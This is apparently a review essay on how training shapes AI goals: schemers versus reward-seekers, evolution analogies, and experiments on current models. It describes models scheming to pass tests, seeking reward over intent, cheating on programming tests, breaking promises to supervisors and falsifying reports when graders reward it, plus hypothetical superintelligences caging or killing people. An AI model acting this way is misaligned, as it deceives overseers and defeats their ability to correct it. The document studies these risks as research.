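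The length of a goal's description also depends on what the network already contains. "Maximise paperclips" looks much simpler than "be helpful and honest" to someone writing a program from scratch. But a network trained on a large share of what people have written already has concepts of help and honesty, so it might need only a few bits to point to them. A schemer also has to work out, on each task, that behaving well serves its long-term goal. That takes extra machinery and time, and training that favours quick answers would penalise this extra reasoning.

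Some evidence suggests that training favours a kind of simplicity. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends a mathematical theory of learning to predict that reinforcement learning moves from simple policies that do badly to complex ones that do well. These stages appeared in a test in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. But this evidence concerns how simple an agent's behaviour is, and a simple goal can require very complicated behaviour.

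### The behavioural selection model

The behavioural selection model (2025) starts from what makes a goal succeed in training. Its basic unit is a cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI that influences the AI's actions. A pattern may be as narrow as one that closes every bracket in a program. It counts as a motivation if it favours actions that the AI expects to lead to some particular thing. Betley (2026) adopts the term "cognitive pattern" in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* and argues that it could help researchers describe language models in a way that better matches how training works.

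The model describes training in four steps:

1. In each task, various patterns push the AI towards various actions.
2. The AI acts, and the grader scores the result.
3. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to high scores, at the expense of the others.
4. The patterns that are strongest when training ends have the most influence on what the AI does after release.

To predict an AI's motivations, we should therefore ask which ones cause behaviour that would strengthen them. Three very different kinds of motivation can do this about equally well.

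A reward-seeker aims at the score itself. High scores strengthen the patterns that produce them, so a competent reward-seeker keeps reinforcing its own motivation. A schemer wants something that requires influence after its release, such as more paperclips in thirty years, so it also tries to score well. The remaining possibility is a mixture of drives, each tied to a context. An AI might try to pass the tests when it writes code and please the reader when it writes an essay, without any goal that covers both.

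Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that whatever makes reward-seekers plausible also makes AIs with similar motivations plausible. One AI might want a high score for the whole task, another might want credit for the single action it is taking, and a third might want influence after release for its own sake. Developers could sometimes tell these AIs apart by credibly offering a high score for obviously harmful behaviour. An AI that wants the score would take the offer, while one that wants influence after release would refuse it, and so would a careful schemer.

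The differences matter most after release. A schemer would probably seek power when it had a good opportunity, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. A reward-seeker may keep following whatever resembles a grader, which could make it easier to control but would not make it safe. An AI with a mixture of drives might behave as it did in training, or one of its drives might become dangerous in a new situation.

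Training puts the goal the developers intended at a disadvantage whenever the grader makes mistakes. If an automatic test wrongly requires a program to return 5 for 2 + 2, an AI that wants to write correct code will fail, while an AI that wants to pass the test will write code that returns 5. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by fixing the tests, or by telling the model during training that they want it to pass the tests.

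### What breaks the tie

If several motivations score equally well, their shares after training depend on what was there before. Suppose an AI starts with 90% of its influence going to the intended motivation, 9% to reward-seeking and 1% to scheming. (These figures are invented.) In each round of training, the reward-seeking and scheming parts score a little better, so their strength grows by 2% relative to the intended one. After 200 rounds they have grown by a factor of about 52:

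| Motivation | Share before training | Relative strength after 200 rounds | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 90% | 0.90 | 15% |
| Reward-seeking | 9% | 4.72 | 77% |
| Scheming | 1% | 0.52 | 9% |

Training has reduced the intended motivation from a large majority to a small minority, but reward-seeking is still nine times as strong as scheming. More training would not change that ratio, because reward-seeking and scheming always score the same. Predicting whether an AI will be a reward-seeker or a schemer therefore requires knowing its starting tendencies.

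Arguments conflict over whether training is more likely to produce schemers or reward-seekers. The counting argument favours schemers, because there are more possible schemers than reward-seekers. Reward-seekers have the advantage that they can skip the schemer's extra reasoning about the distant future. Even an AI that began as a schemer might gradually become a reward-seeker if it only ever had to score well, because the parts of it that encoded its original reason for scoring well would fall out of use.

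A model's pretraining text also affects how it behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI to the training text cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving AI made the model behave worse. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning works partly by matching problems to reasoning patterns the model has already learned, though it can also improve those patterns. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, tendencies that start out strong get stronger.

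Chance may also affect which motivations an AI develops. An AI that never happens to try a particular form of cheating can't be rewarded for it. If a grader catches a clumsy early attempt, the AI may stop trying and never discover the subtle version that would have worked. When the outcome depends on such accidents, predictions based only on which motivations score best will often be wrong.

Developers also select among models when they decide which to release. They can reject a model that misbehaves in tests it was not trained on, which makes crude reward-seekers less likely to be released. A schemer that recognises the tests would pass them, so the same practice could favour schemers if developers can't detect them.

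In the model, any behaviour fits some collection of motivations, a weakness that recalls Shah's twitching robot. We can therefore use the model to predict behaviour only if we add a claim about which motivations are likely to begin with. The model is mainly useful for separating what we can work out (which motivations would score well) from what we have to measure.

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, listed hypotheses about the goals of future AIs. An AI might end up with the goals in its developers' written specification, the goals they actually intended, or a distorted version of either. It might instead want reward, or things that helped it get reward in training, such as knowledge and resources. Kokotajlo also included the possibilities that an AI's goals would be a compromise between these or would fit none of them.

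The list sorts goals by their content, while the behavioural selection model sorts them by their relation to the score. An AI with a distorted version of its specification could therefore count as a schemer if the distorted goal was long-term, or the goal could be part of a mixture if it applied only in some contexts. The list gives more attention to the possibility that training mostly works. It doesn't provide a way to assign probabilities, so it is more useful for checking that a forecaster hasn't overlooked a possibility.

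### Varied training and general strategies

Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, try to replace some of this verbal reasoning with measurement. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), they introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model, such as a habit of reasoning about the grader, become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare these pressures and test claims about them. The team checked it on several training set-ups and models.

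Researchers could use such measurements to test a hypothesis from an earlier and simpler model, *Physics of RL*, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Reward-seeking can work across many environments because every environment has a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) similarly calls it a "natural attractor", since keeping track of the grader is a reliable way to score well under almost any scoring rule.

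The argument begins by sorting an AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the share that do, then in the simplest case p changes at a rate proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (average score with such reasoning − average score without it)

Biologists use the same equation for a gene spreading through a population. Growth is slow while p is tiny, speeds up in the middle and levels off near 1. The difference in scores can change, because each way of working improves with practice. Reward-seeking can therefore win either by scoring better from the start or by starting out equal and improving faster.

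Suppose there is enough computing power for 100 units of practice. With one environment, either a local trick or a general strategy can get all 100 units. With the practice split evenly across 100 environments, a local trick that works in only one of them gets one unit. If practising the general strategy in one environment is worth a tenth as much in each of the others (an invented figure), the strategy gets the equivalent of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 units in every environment, almost eleven times as much as any local trick.

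In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the AI is trained in enough different environments. The rarer it is at first, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is nearly linear on a log-log plot. This holds only if reasoning about reward improves scores on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as local skills do. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that improving at a task through either reward reasoning or local skills has no effect on the other.

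But the same reasoning applies to any general strategy, including working out what the user wants and doing it. Where graders are accurate, this strategy would score as well as reward-seeking, and more varied training environments should help both. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where graders make mistakes that an AI can foresee. The reasoning is therefore a better guide to whether mixtures of narrow drives will decline than to what will replace them.

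### How to test these theories

Researchers could test the prediction about variety by training copies of one model on, say, 5, 50 and 500 environments, using the same amount of computing power for each, and measuring how often each copy reasons about its grader. If copies trained on more environments didn't do so more often, even though reward-seeking scored better and generalized well, the prediction would be in doubt.

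*Physics of RL* proposes testing the individual parts as well. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward helps by a known amount, and train a model to do a little of it beforehand. They could then check several things:

- whether its frequency follows the expected S-shaped curve in a single environment
- whether a larger advantage makes it spread faster
- whether it carries over to new environments better than local skills do
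- whether it needs less of a head start when there are more environments

Existing training runs are a weaker test. One set of experiments found more reward-seeking at later stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3. Neither result isolates the effect of variety, since neither compared more and less varied training with everything else equal. A defender of the theory could also say that Olmo's training was not varied enough, but that reply would be fair only if defenders had stated in advance how much variety the theory requires.

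These theories make firmer predictions about the next few generations of models than the Omohundro–Bostrom theory does. The predictions involve quantities that researchers can measure, and they can be shown wrong within months. Even so, Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, urges humility about how well anyone can predict the effects of training changes that target a model's motivations rather than its actions.

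Arguments from training are weaker when applied to a superintelligence. They cover only systems that developers train in roughly the way the arguments describe, whereas the older theory is meant to apply to any capable agent with long-term goals, however it came about. If large numbers of AIs build a superintelligence, they might shape its motivations in fine detail by methods that do not exist yet, and today's measurements might not apply to it.

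A forecast also needs both kinds of theory. A theory of training might help us estimate how likely an AI is to have long-term goals of its own, and instrumental convergence might help us predict what it would do if it had them. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that training will produce an AI with such goals, and a 50% chance that an AI with such goals would try to disempower humanity. The chance of an attempt by this route is then 10%. If experiments persuaded them to lower the 20% to 5%, the result would fall to 2.5%, even if their view of instrumental convergence stayed the same.

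## Comparisons with evolution and with human beings

Theories of training are less reliable for systems far more capable than today's. Another way to predict what such a system would want is to compare it with existing minds. Most of these comparisons involve human beings, as products of either evolution or their upbringing.

An analogy of this kind is informative only if the same causal mechanism operates in both cases. Researchers test drugs on rats because rats and humans share many of the receptors that drugs act on. If a drug acted on a receptor that only rats have, the rats would be just as likely to recover whether or not the drug helped people, so the experiment would provide no evidence about people.

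In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warn against expecting an AI to be kind because people often are. They compare this to someone who has studied only biological arms and so might expect a robot arm to need soft skin and a supply of blood. Our arms have both mostly because of what evolution can easily build, and a metal arm that runs on electricity needs neither. The analogy at the centre of their own book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), can be tested the same way, by asking whether the reasons behind the biological case also hold for an AI.

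### The argument from evolution

The book's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes.
2. In humans it produced a mixture of drives, such as hunger, lust and the desire for status, which led to reproduction in the conditions our ancestors lived in.
3. Conditions changed, and the drives no longer led so reliably to reproduction. People now use contraception and join celibate religious orders.
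4. Training similarly favours whatever scores well. An AI will therefore end up wanting things that went along with high scores in training, and once it has more power it will pursue them in ways its designers never intended.

The book illustrates this with Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users engaged. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes four versions of what Mink does after it becomes superintelligent. In the simplest, it cages people and makes them chat with it all day and express delight. In the second, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills all humans. In the third, it discovers that certain strings of nonsense trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does, much as opioids affect people. In the fourth, it prefers angry partners, for no foreseeable reason.

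Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an AI's goals will differ from the intended ones and that nobody can predict how. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the second claim as saying that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained reveals little about what it will want in other conditions. Neither claim implies that the AI will be dangerous, since an AI that was slightly too eager to please would also have unintended goals. The danger comes from instrumental convergence, as *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the book's online supplement, explains. The evolution analogy supports only the premise that the AI's final goals will be unintended.

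### What evolution could not reach

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the main objection to the analogy in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Evolution can act on a mind only through the genome, which contains nothing that an organism learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, directly adjusts every weight in the network.

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, take up more than a thousand times as much storage as the human genome would. The genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, which come to 750 megabytes at two bits each. The model has 405 billion weights, which come to 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

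Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to someone who trains an algorithm that then trains a network. It would be no surprise if that person could not predict the network's quirks, but we could infer little from this about how well somebody could predict a network they trained directly, on data they had chosen. They think human learning is a closer match to training a network directly, because it also acts on the connections that determine behaviour. If a child grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral, we can predict with high reliability that the child will think so too.

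In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues that the sudden rise in human abilities gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. For a long time, hardly any of what a person learned over decades survived their death, and human abilities rose sharply once people could pass on a substantial amount of knowledge. AI training does not keep throwing away what a network has learned. The speed of these gains matters to the analogy because people invented contraception far faster than natural selection could respond, whereas developers can retrain an AI that starts to go wrong, at least while it is too weak to stop them.

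### The replies

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference between genomes and weights, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* they argue that it makes kindness less likely in an AI. Our ancestors did better if others thought they were good friends. A small genome could not hold complete instructions for faking friendship, and people needed to seem honest long before they were clever enough to work out when lying was safe. Genes that made people genuine friends were a simpler solution. A large network can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can learn to sound friendly without caring about anyone.

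They also reject the idea that developers could raise an AI like a child. Culture shapes children as it does because of the kind of brain they start with. People wince when they see someone else drop a rock on a toe, perhaps because our ancestors came to understand other people by using their own brains as a model. An AI starts without a human body or a humanlike brain to use as a model, so it has to learn about people from scratch. The same lessons might therefore affect it quite differently.

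A commenter, S.K., disputes the moneylending example, pointing out that a strict upbringing does not reliably stop people from having extramarital sex. This is a fair objection to part of the example, because Barnett and colleagues describe what a person comes to believe is wrong, whereas a prediction about a superintelligence also has to cover what it would do under strong temptation.

Others dispute that human learning is the closer match. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, notes that a network usually learns in a separate training phase before anyone uses it, while people learn all the time. The network also needs an internet's worth of text. In a comment on *natural selection vs gradient descent*, Charlie Steiner suggests that the best comparison may change. If future systems do much of their learning after training, using methods they acquired during training,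 gradient descent would be roughly comparable to evolution, and those methods to the human brain.

Barnett and colleagues seem right that human evolution is poor evidence about how far an AI's goals will stray from the intended ones. But being able to adjust every weight does not guarantee that developers will get the goal they intended. Training could adjust every weight of the game-playing agent, and it still learned to run to the right instead of pursuing the coin. *natural selection vs gradient descent* treats evolution as a good example of how a trained system need not want its reward. The game-playing agent is a better example, because it was trained by the same mechanism as today's AIs.

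Yudkowsky and Soares's reply has a weakness too. They argue that there are many more ways for a network to sound friendly than to be friendly. This is a counting argument, so its conclusion depends partly on what the network has already learned from human text. They answer that a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. That is true, but the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments found that adding stories about well-behaved AIs to the training data changed how a model behaved, so learning to predict text can affect more than a model's knowledge.

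### People who do not want power

We can also use people to test the theory. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong and colleagues start from the idea that an AI could have any motivation a human has. If so, Omohundro's drives should also appear in humans, but they fit humans poorly. The people closest to being expected-utility maximisers are probably financial traders, and only when they are at work. Many people turn down high-powered careers, and some damage their brains by drinking. The Puritan minister John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan.

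Omohundro had cited people's desire to improve themselves as evidence for his theory. Armstrong and colleagues reply that people who have no such desire should then count as evidence against it. To maintain that AIs would very likely have these drives, a defender has to accept at least one of two further claims:

- Superintelligent AIs would have different motivations from a significant part of the human race.
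- Ordinary humans would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

Armstrong and colleagues found this position plausible but saw no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

One reader objected that giving up some rationality for pleasure is no counterexample, because rationality is only an instrumental goal. People who spend their savings on a trip to Tahiti do not refute the claim that they earned the money to buy things they wanted. This objection defends Goal Realization well, since rationality and money can be useful to people who trade them away. It gives less support to Goal Pursuit and none to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the reader concedes that agents often stop pursuing useful things when something else matters more to them.

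Another reader argued that people neglect self-improvement because of limits that hardly any AI would share. Learning takes years, careers are short, mental ability declines with age, and people heavily discount the future. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit 40 years away is worth about 14% of the same benefit today, and at 10%, about 2%. An AI with human motives but without these limits might study and save far more than people do.

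This gives some support to the claim that superintelligent humans would change. Most people have also never had a realistic chance of great power, so we don't know how many would refuse it. But some people turn down money or promotions they could easily have, because they want a quiet life or think the job is wrong, and greater intelligence would not obviously change their minds.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to rely mainly on the other claim, that AIs would differ from people. They favour enhancing human intelligence, and S.K. similarly expects superintelligent humans to be easier to align because they would keep most human instincts. On this view, the fact that many people do not seek power is not reassuring, because an AI would lack whatever restrains them. But whether an AI would lack those restraints depends on what training produces, which is disputed. If training on human text gives AIs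 many of them, then people who do not seek power are relevant evidence.

### Whether humans have final goals

The fourth challenge to the Omohundro–Bostrom theory that Häggström examined in 2019 was "the messy case of human motivations". The theory describes agents with final goals, but it is debatable whether humans have any. People search for the meaning of life, try out one ambition after another, and change their aims under the influence of friends, religion and advertising. If humans, the most familiar example of general intelligence, don't fit the theory, a superintelligence might not either.

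Häggström suggested in 2021 that this flexibility could be a sign of confusion. Humans can't see clearly what they want, so they experiment until something feels right. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would know exactly what it wanted and would not be distracted from it. Häggström thought one of the closest human equivalents was a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for his next dose.

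Nobody would attribute the addict's single-mindedness to high intelligence. The example fits the orthogonality thesis, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent's goals would become clearer as it became more intelligent. Häggström's account also assumes that a clear-sighted agent has a definite goal to find. An AI whose training left it with a mixture of drives might understand itself perfectly and find no single final goal.

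Such an AI could still seek some instrumental goals. A student with no idea what career to choose has good reason to stay healthy, save money and get a degree. The absence of clear final goals is therefore only a minor problem for Goal Realization. It is a bigger problem for goal preservation and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent that is still working out what it wants has less reason to protect its current goals, or to sacrifice everything else for one of them.

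### How the choice of comparison drives the prediction

*selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders also work through the genome, yet they often get the traits they select for. This suggests that the narrowness of the genome was not the only reason natural selection failed to make people want children above all else. Breeders' ability to watch the results and choose again may also matter. However, the comparison may not hold for a superintelligent AI, which could understand its training in a way that no animal has understood a breeding programme.

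The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AIs will literally evolve by natural selection, which would give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, examines that argument. Boudry thinks that whether people should fear a superintelligent machine depends crucially on whether it evolved in this way. AIs would evolve as organisms do if they copied themselves with variations and the copies that spread fastest took over. This kind of selection is much weaker while developers decide which models to train and keep.

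| Comparison | What it suggests about an AI's goals |
|---|---|
| Natural selection and humans | They will depart from the training target, in ways nobody can predict |
| Learning within a human life | They will be close to what the AI was taught |
| Selective breeding | They will fit what developers select for, perhaps with side effects |
| Natural selection among AIs | They will include survival, dominance and resources |

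People who compare AI with evolution can still draw different lessons from it. Miller and colleagues thought that thousands of equally matched AIs in fierce competition might converge on one goal that helped them survive. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* points out that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet this has produced great diversity rather than a single super-plankton that displaced the rest. That is some evidence against a single winner, but weaker evidence against a shared goal, because organisms can differ greatly in form while selection pushes all of them towards survival and reproduction.

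The choice of comparison can change the prediction a lot. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI has a 90% chance of ending up with seriously unintended goals if evolution is the right comparison, and a 30% chance if human learning is. Someone who is 80% sure that evolution fits better should put the overall chance at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. Someone who is 80% sure that human learning fits better should put it at 42%, even if the two agree on every fact about evolution and about children.

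A reader who cannot tell which comparison is right could weight them equally and arrive at 60%. If the reader also sees a 50% chance that neither comparison fits, and would have said 50% without any analogy, the estimate becomes 55%, only five points higher than it would have been without the two analogies.

The evolution analogy may add little for someone who knows how AI systems work. A participant in the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* accepts that, for someone who knows nothing about neural networks, evolution is a better guide to them than a car or a rock would be. But a fairly small amount of direct knowledge makes the analogy redundant. Yudkowsky and Soares advise caution with generic biological analogies but think that narrow, specific ones are sometimes useful for building intuition. The evolution analogy is useful in this way because it suggests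 that an AI's goals might diverge from its training target when its circumstances change. Researchers can test that on the networks directly, and their results should count for much more than the history of our species.

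## Controlled experiments on current models

Researchers can change one thing about an AI model, such as its instructions or training data, run it hundreds of times and compare the results. Current models are not superintelligent, but some predictions about superintelligence rest on claims that researchers can test on them now. These claims concern whether models have stable preferences, whether their mistakes look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, whether they aim at reward, and whether they take useful steps that nobody asked for.

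### Stable preferences

The argument from money pumps suggests that more capable agents will have more consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this on 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as one in which AIs can legally own property. They showed each model many pairs of descriptions and required it to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer. They also swapped the order of the options, since models often favour whichever comes first.

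They then fitted a formula that gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts how often the model will choose x over y:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better the formula fits, the closer the model's answers come to a single ranking.

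The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, preferences were circular in less than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected if answers were chosen by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

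Some of the preferences bear on instrumental convergence. The larger the model, the more it disliked futures in which its strong preferences had been reversed, as goal preservation predicts. Mazeika and colleagues stressed that this does not show models actively resisting such changes. The results on power were more reassuring. Models had a moderate preference for outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, and this did not grow with size. Larger models had a stronger dislike of outcomes that would give an AI coercive power.

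The main criticism is that the method forces a choice. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" cannot reveal a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes, so the method partly builds in the completeness it is supposed to test. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. They also put 180 survey questions to five leading models. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries' responses.

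*Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer moral dilemmas with "Equal" or "Depends". This is an improvement, but answering "Depends" is still only a self-report. A stronger test for a gap would add a small bonus to one option, like the dollar in Thornley's example of the egg and the wedding album, and check whether the model still had no preference.

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might not motivate a model to do anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the measurement on seven models. The rankings were very consistent and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other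 models judged the work without seeing the incentive.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause as the prize, or no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell. The prizes did have some effect, since the models did worse work when the prize was harmful. A model might also care about an outcome but doubt that its essay would bring it about, so the experiment does not prove that the rankings have no effect on behavior. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations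 and which requests they refused.

Research suggests that models are less consistent in what they choose than in what they say they prefer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies choices between real tasks, cites an experiment by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence. Consistent questionnaire answers are therefore modest evidence that a model is becoming an expected-utility maximiser. A model that had only absorbed consistent opinions from its training text would give much the same answers.

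### A wrong goal or a hot mess

If an AI pursues a wrong goal, its mistakes should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether they do by splitting errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so all of its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1. Both models are always off by 4, but only the first is always off in the same direction.

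Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

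Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

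From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are evidence against picturing today's models as single-minded maximisers. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as variance falls. If squared bias falls from 8 to 0.5 and variance falls from 2 to 1.5, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 75%. Averaging several attempts also reduced variance, so a system that can check its own work may be more coherent than a single attempt suggests. Such averaging is often impossible for actions in the world, because they can't be undone.

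A more serious limit is that the tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believed that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error could become the main kind of error as models improve. The Omohundro–Bostrom theory is about that case. A schemer would be even harder to detect with these tests, because it would try to answer them correctly.

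### How narrow training spreads

Another group of experiments tests the premise that training can produce motives its designers never intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Models trained on the same code did not become misaligned in this way when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The models must therefore have picked up something about the intention behind the code.

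Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the effect is broad but uneven, with some questions drawing far worse answers than others. They varied the learning schedule, hoping to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. The model's internal activity as it read a question before the narrow training partly predicted whether it would answer that question badly afterwards. This fits the view that a model's starting tendencies help determine how training changes it.

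*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites experiments in which models whose training rewarded cheating learned to cheat on their tasks and also misbehaved on unrelated prompts. Telling the models during training that the cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehavior but did not always remove it.

These results are good evidence that the behaviour developers train into a model does not determine what else it will do. They are much better evidence that an AI may have unintended goals than that it will seek power, since a model that gives hostile answers to some questions may not be pursuing any goal. The same mechanism could also help developers, because the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments suggest that good behaviour might spread too.

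### Does the model serve its grader?

To tell models that want to help from models that want a high score, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believes about its grader. The procedure in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* has four steps:

1. Write thousands of fake articles, memos and papers about a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and somebody else, such as the users, prefers the opposite style.
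2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train another copy on documents in which the two preferences are reversed.
4. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks and compare how often they use each style.

The researchers chose trivial styles, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither was better. The documents described what the grader wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, because a model might have imitated the example. The researchers also kept the preference out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

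The experiment used two authorities with conflicting preferences because, in early trials, a model that learned only what the grader liked often inferred that users liked it too. A helpful model and a reward-seeker therefore both changed their style, so the change could not be used to distinguish them.

To check the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests.

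They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so they were not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

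| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A model that did what its developers wanted would have shown the opposite pattern, so this is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. A similar gap appeared in a test of whether the model would falsify a report.

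Redwood Research supplied two more models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was weaker and less certain on some of them. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from a schemer that pleases the grader to protect some other goal.

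### Instrumental goals

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 scenarios in six categories, including self-replication and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model judges whether each response shows the behaviour being tested.

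*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) ran the benchmark on 16 checkpoints of a small version of Olmo 3. GPT-4o was the main judge, and a Gemini model checked its verdicts.

| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | Agreement between the judges |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% | 64.5% |
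| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88.2% |

The rate peaked early and then fell below its starting level. It should have kept rising if reinforcement learning steadily strengthened instrumental goals. A larger Olmo model's rate also started at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%, though the team did not test the stages in between.

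The peak is doubtful. GPT-4o marked 46% of responses as instrumental, so a second judge that ignored the responses would still have agreed with it between 46% and 54% of the time. The actual agreement was 55%, which is barely higher. The final decline is more convincing, but Alparslan and colleagues point out that the model might have become less likely to express instrumental reasoning without losing the underlying tendency. The model's reinforcement learning also rewarded answers to problems that a program could check, such as mathematics, where acquiring resources hardly helps.

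Many of the scenarios also push models towards the behaviour they measure. One asks a model how it would handle sceptics at a climate conference and invites it to include steps that people might not notice, so a model that lists such steps is partly doing what it was asked.

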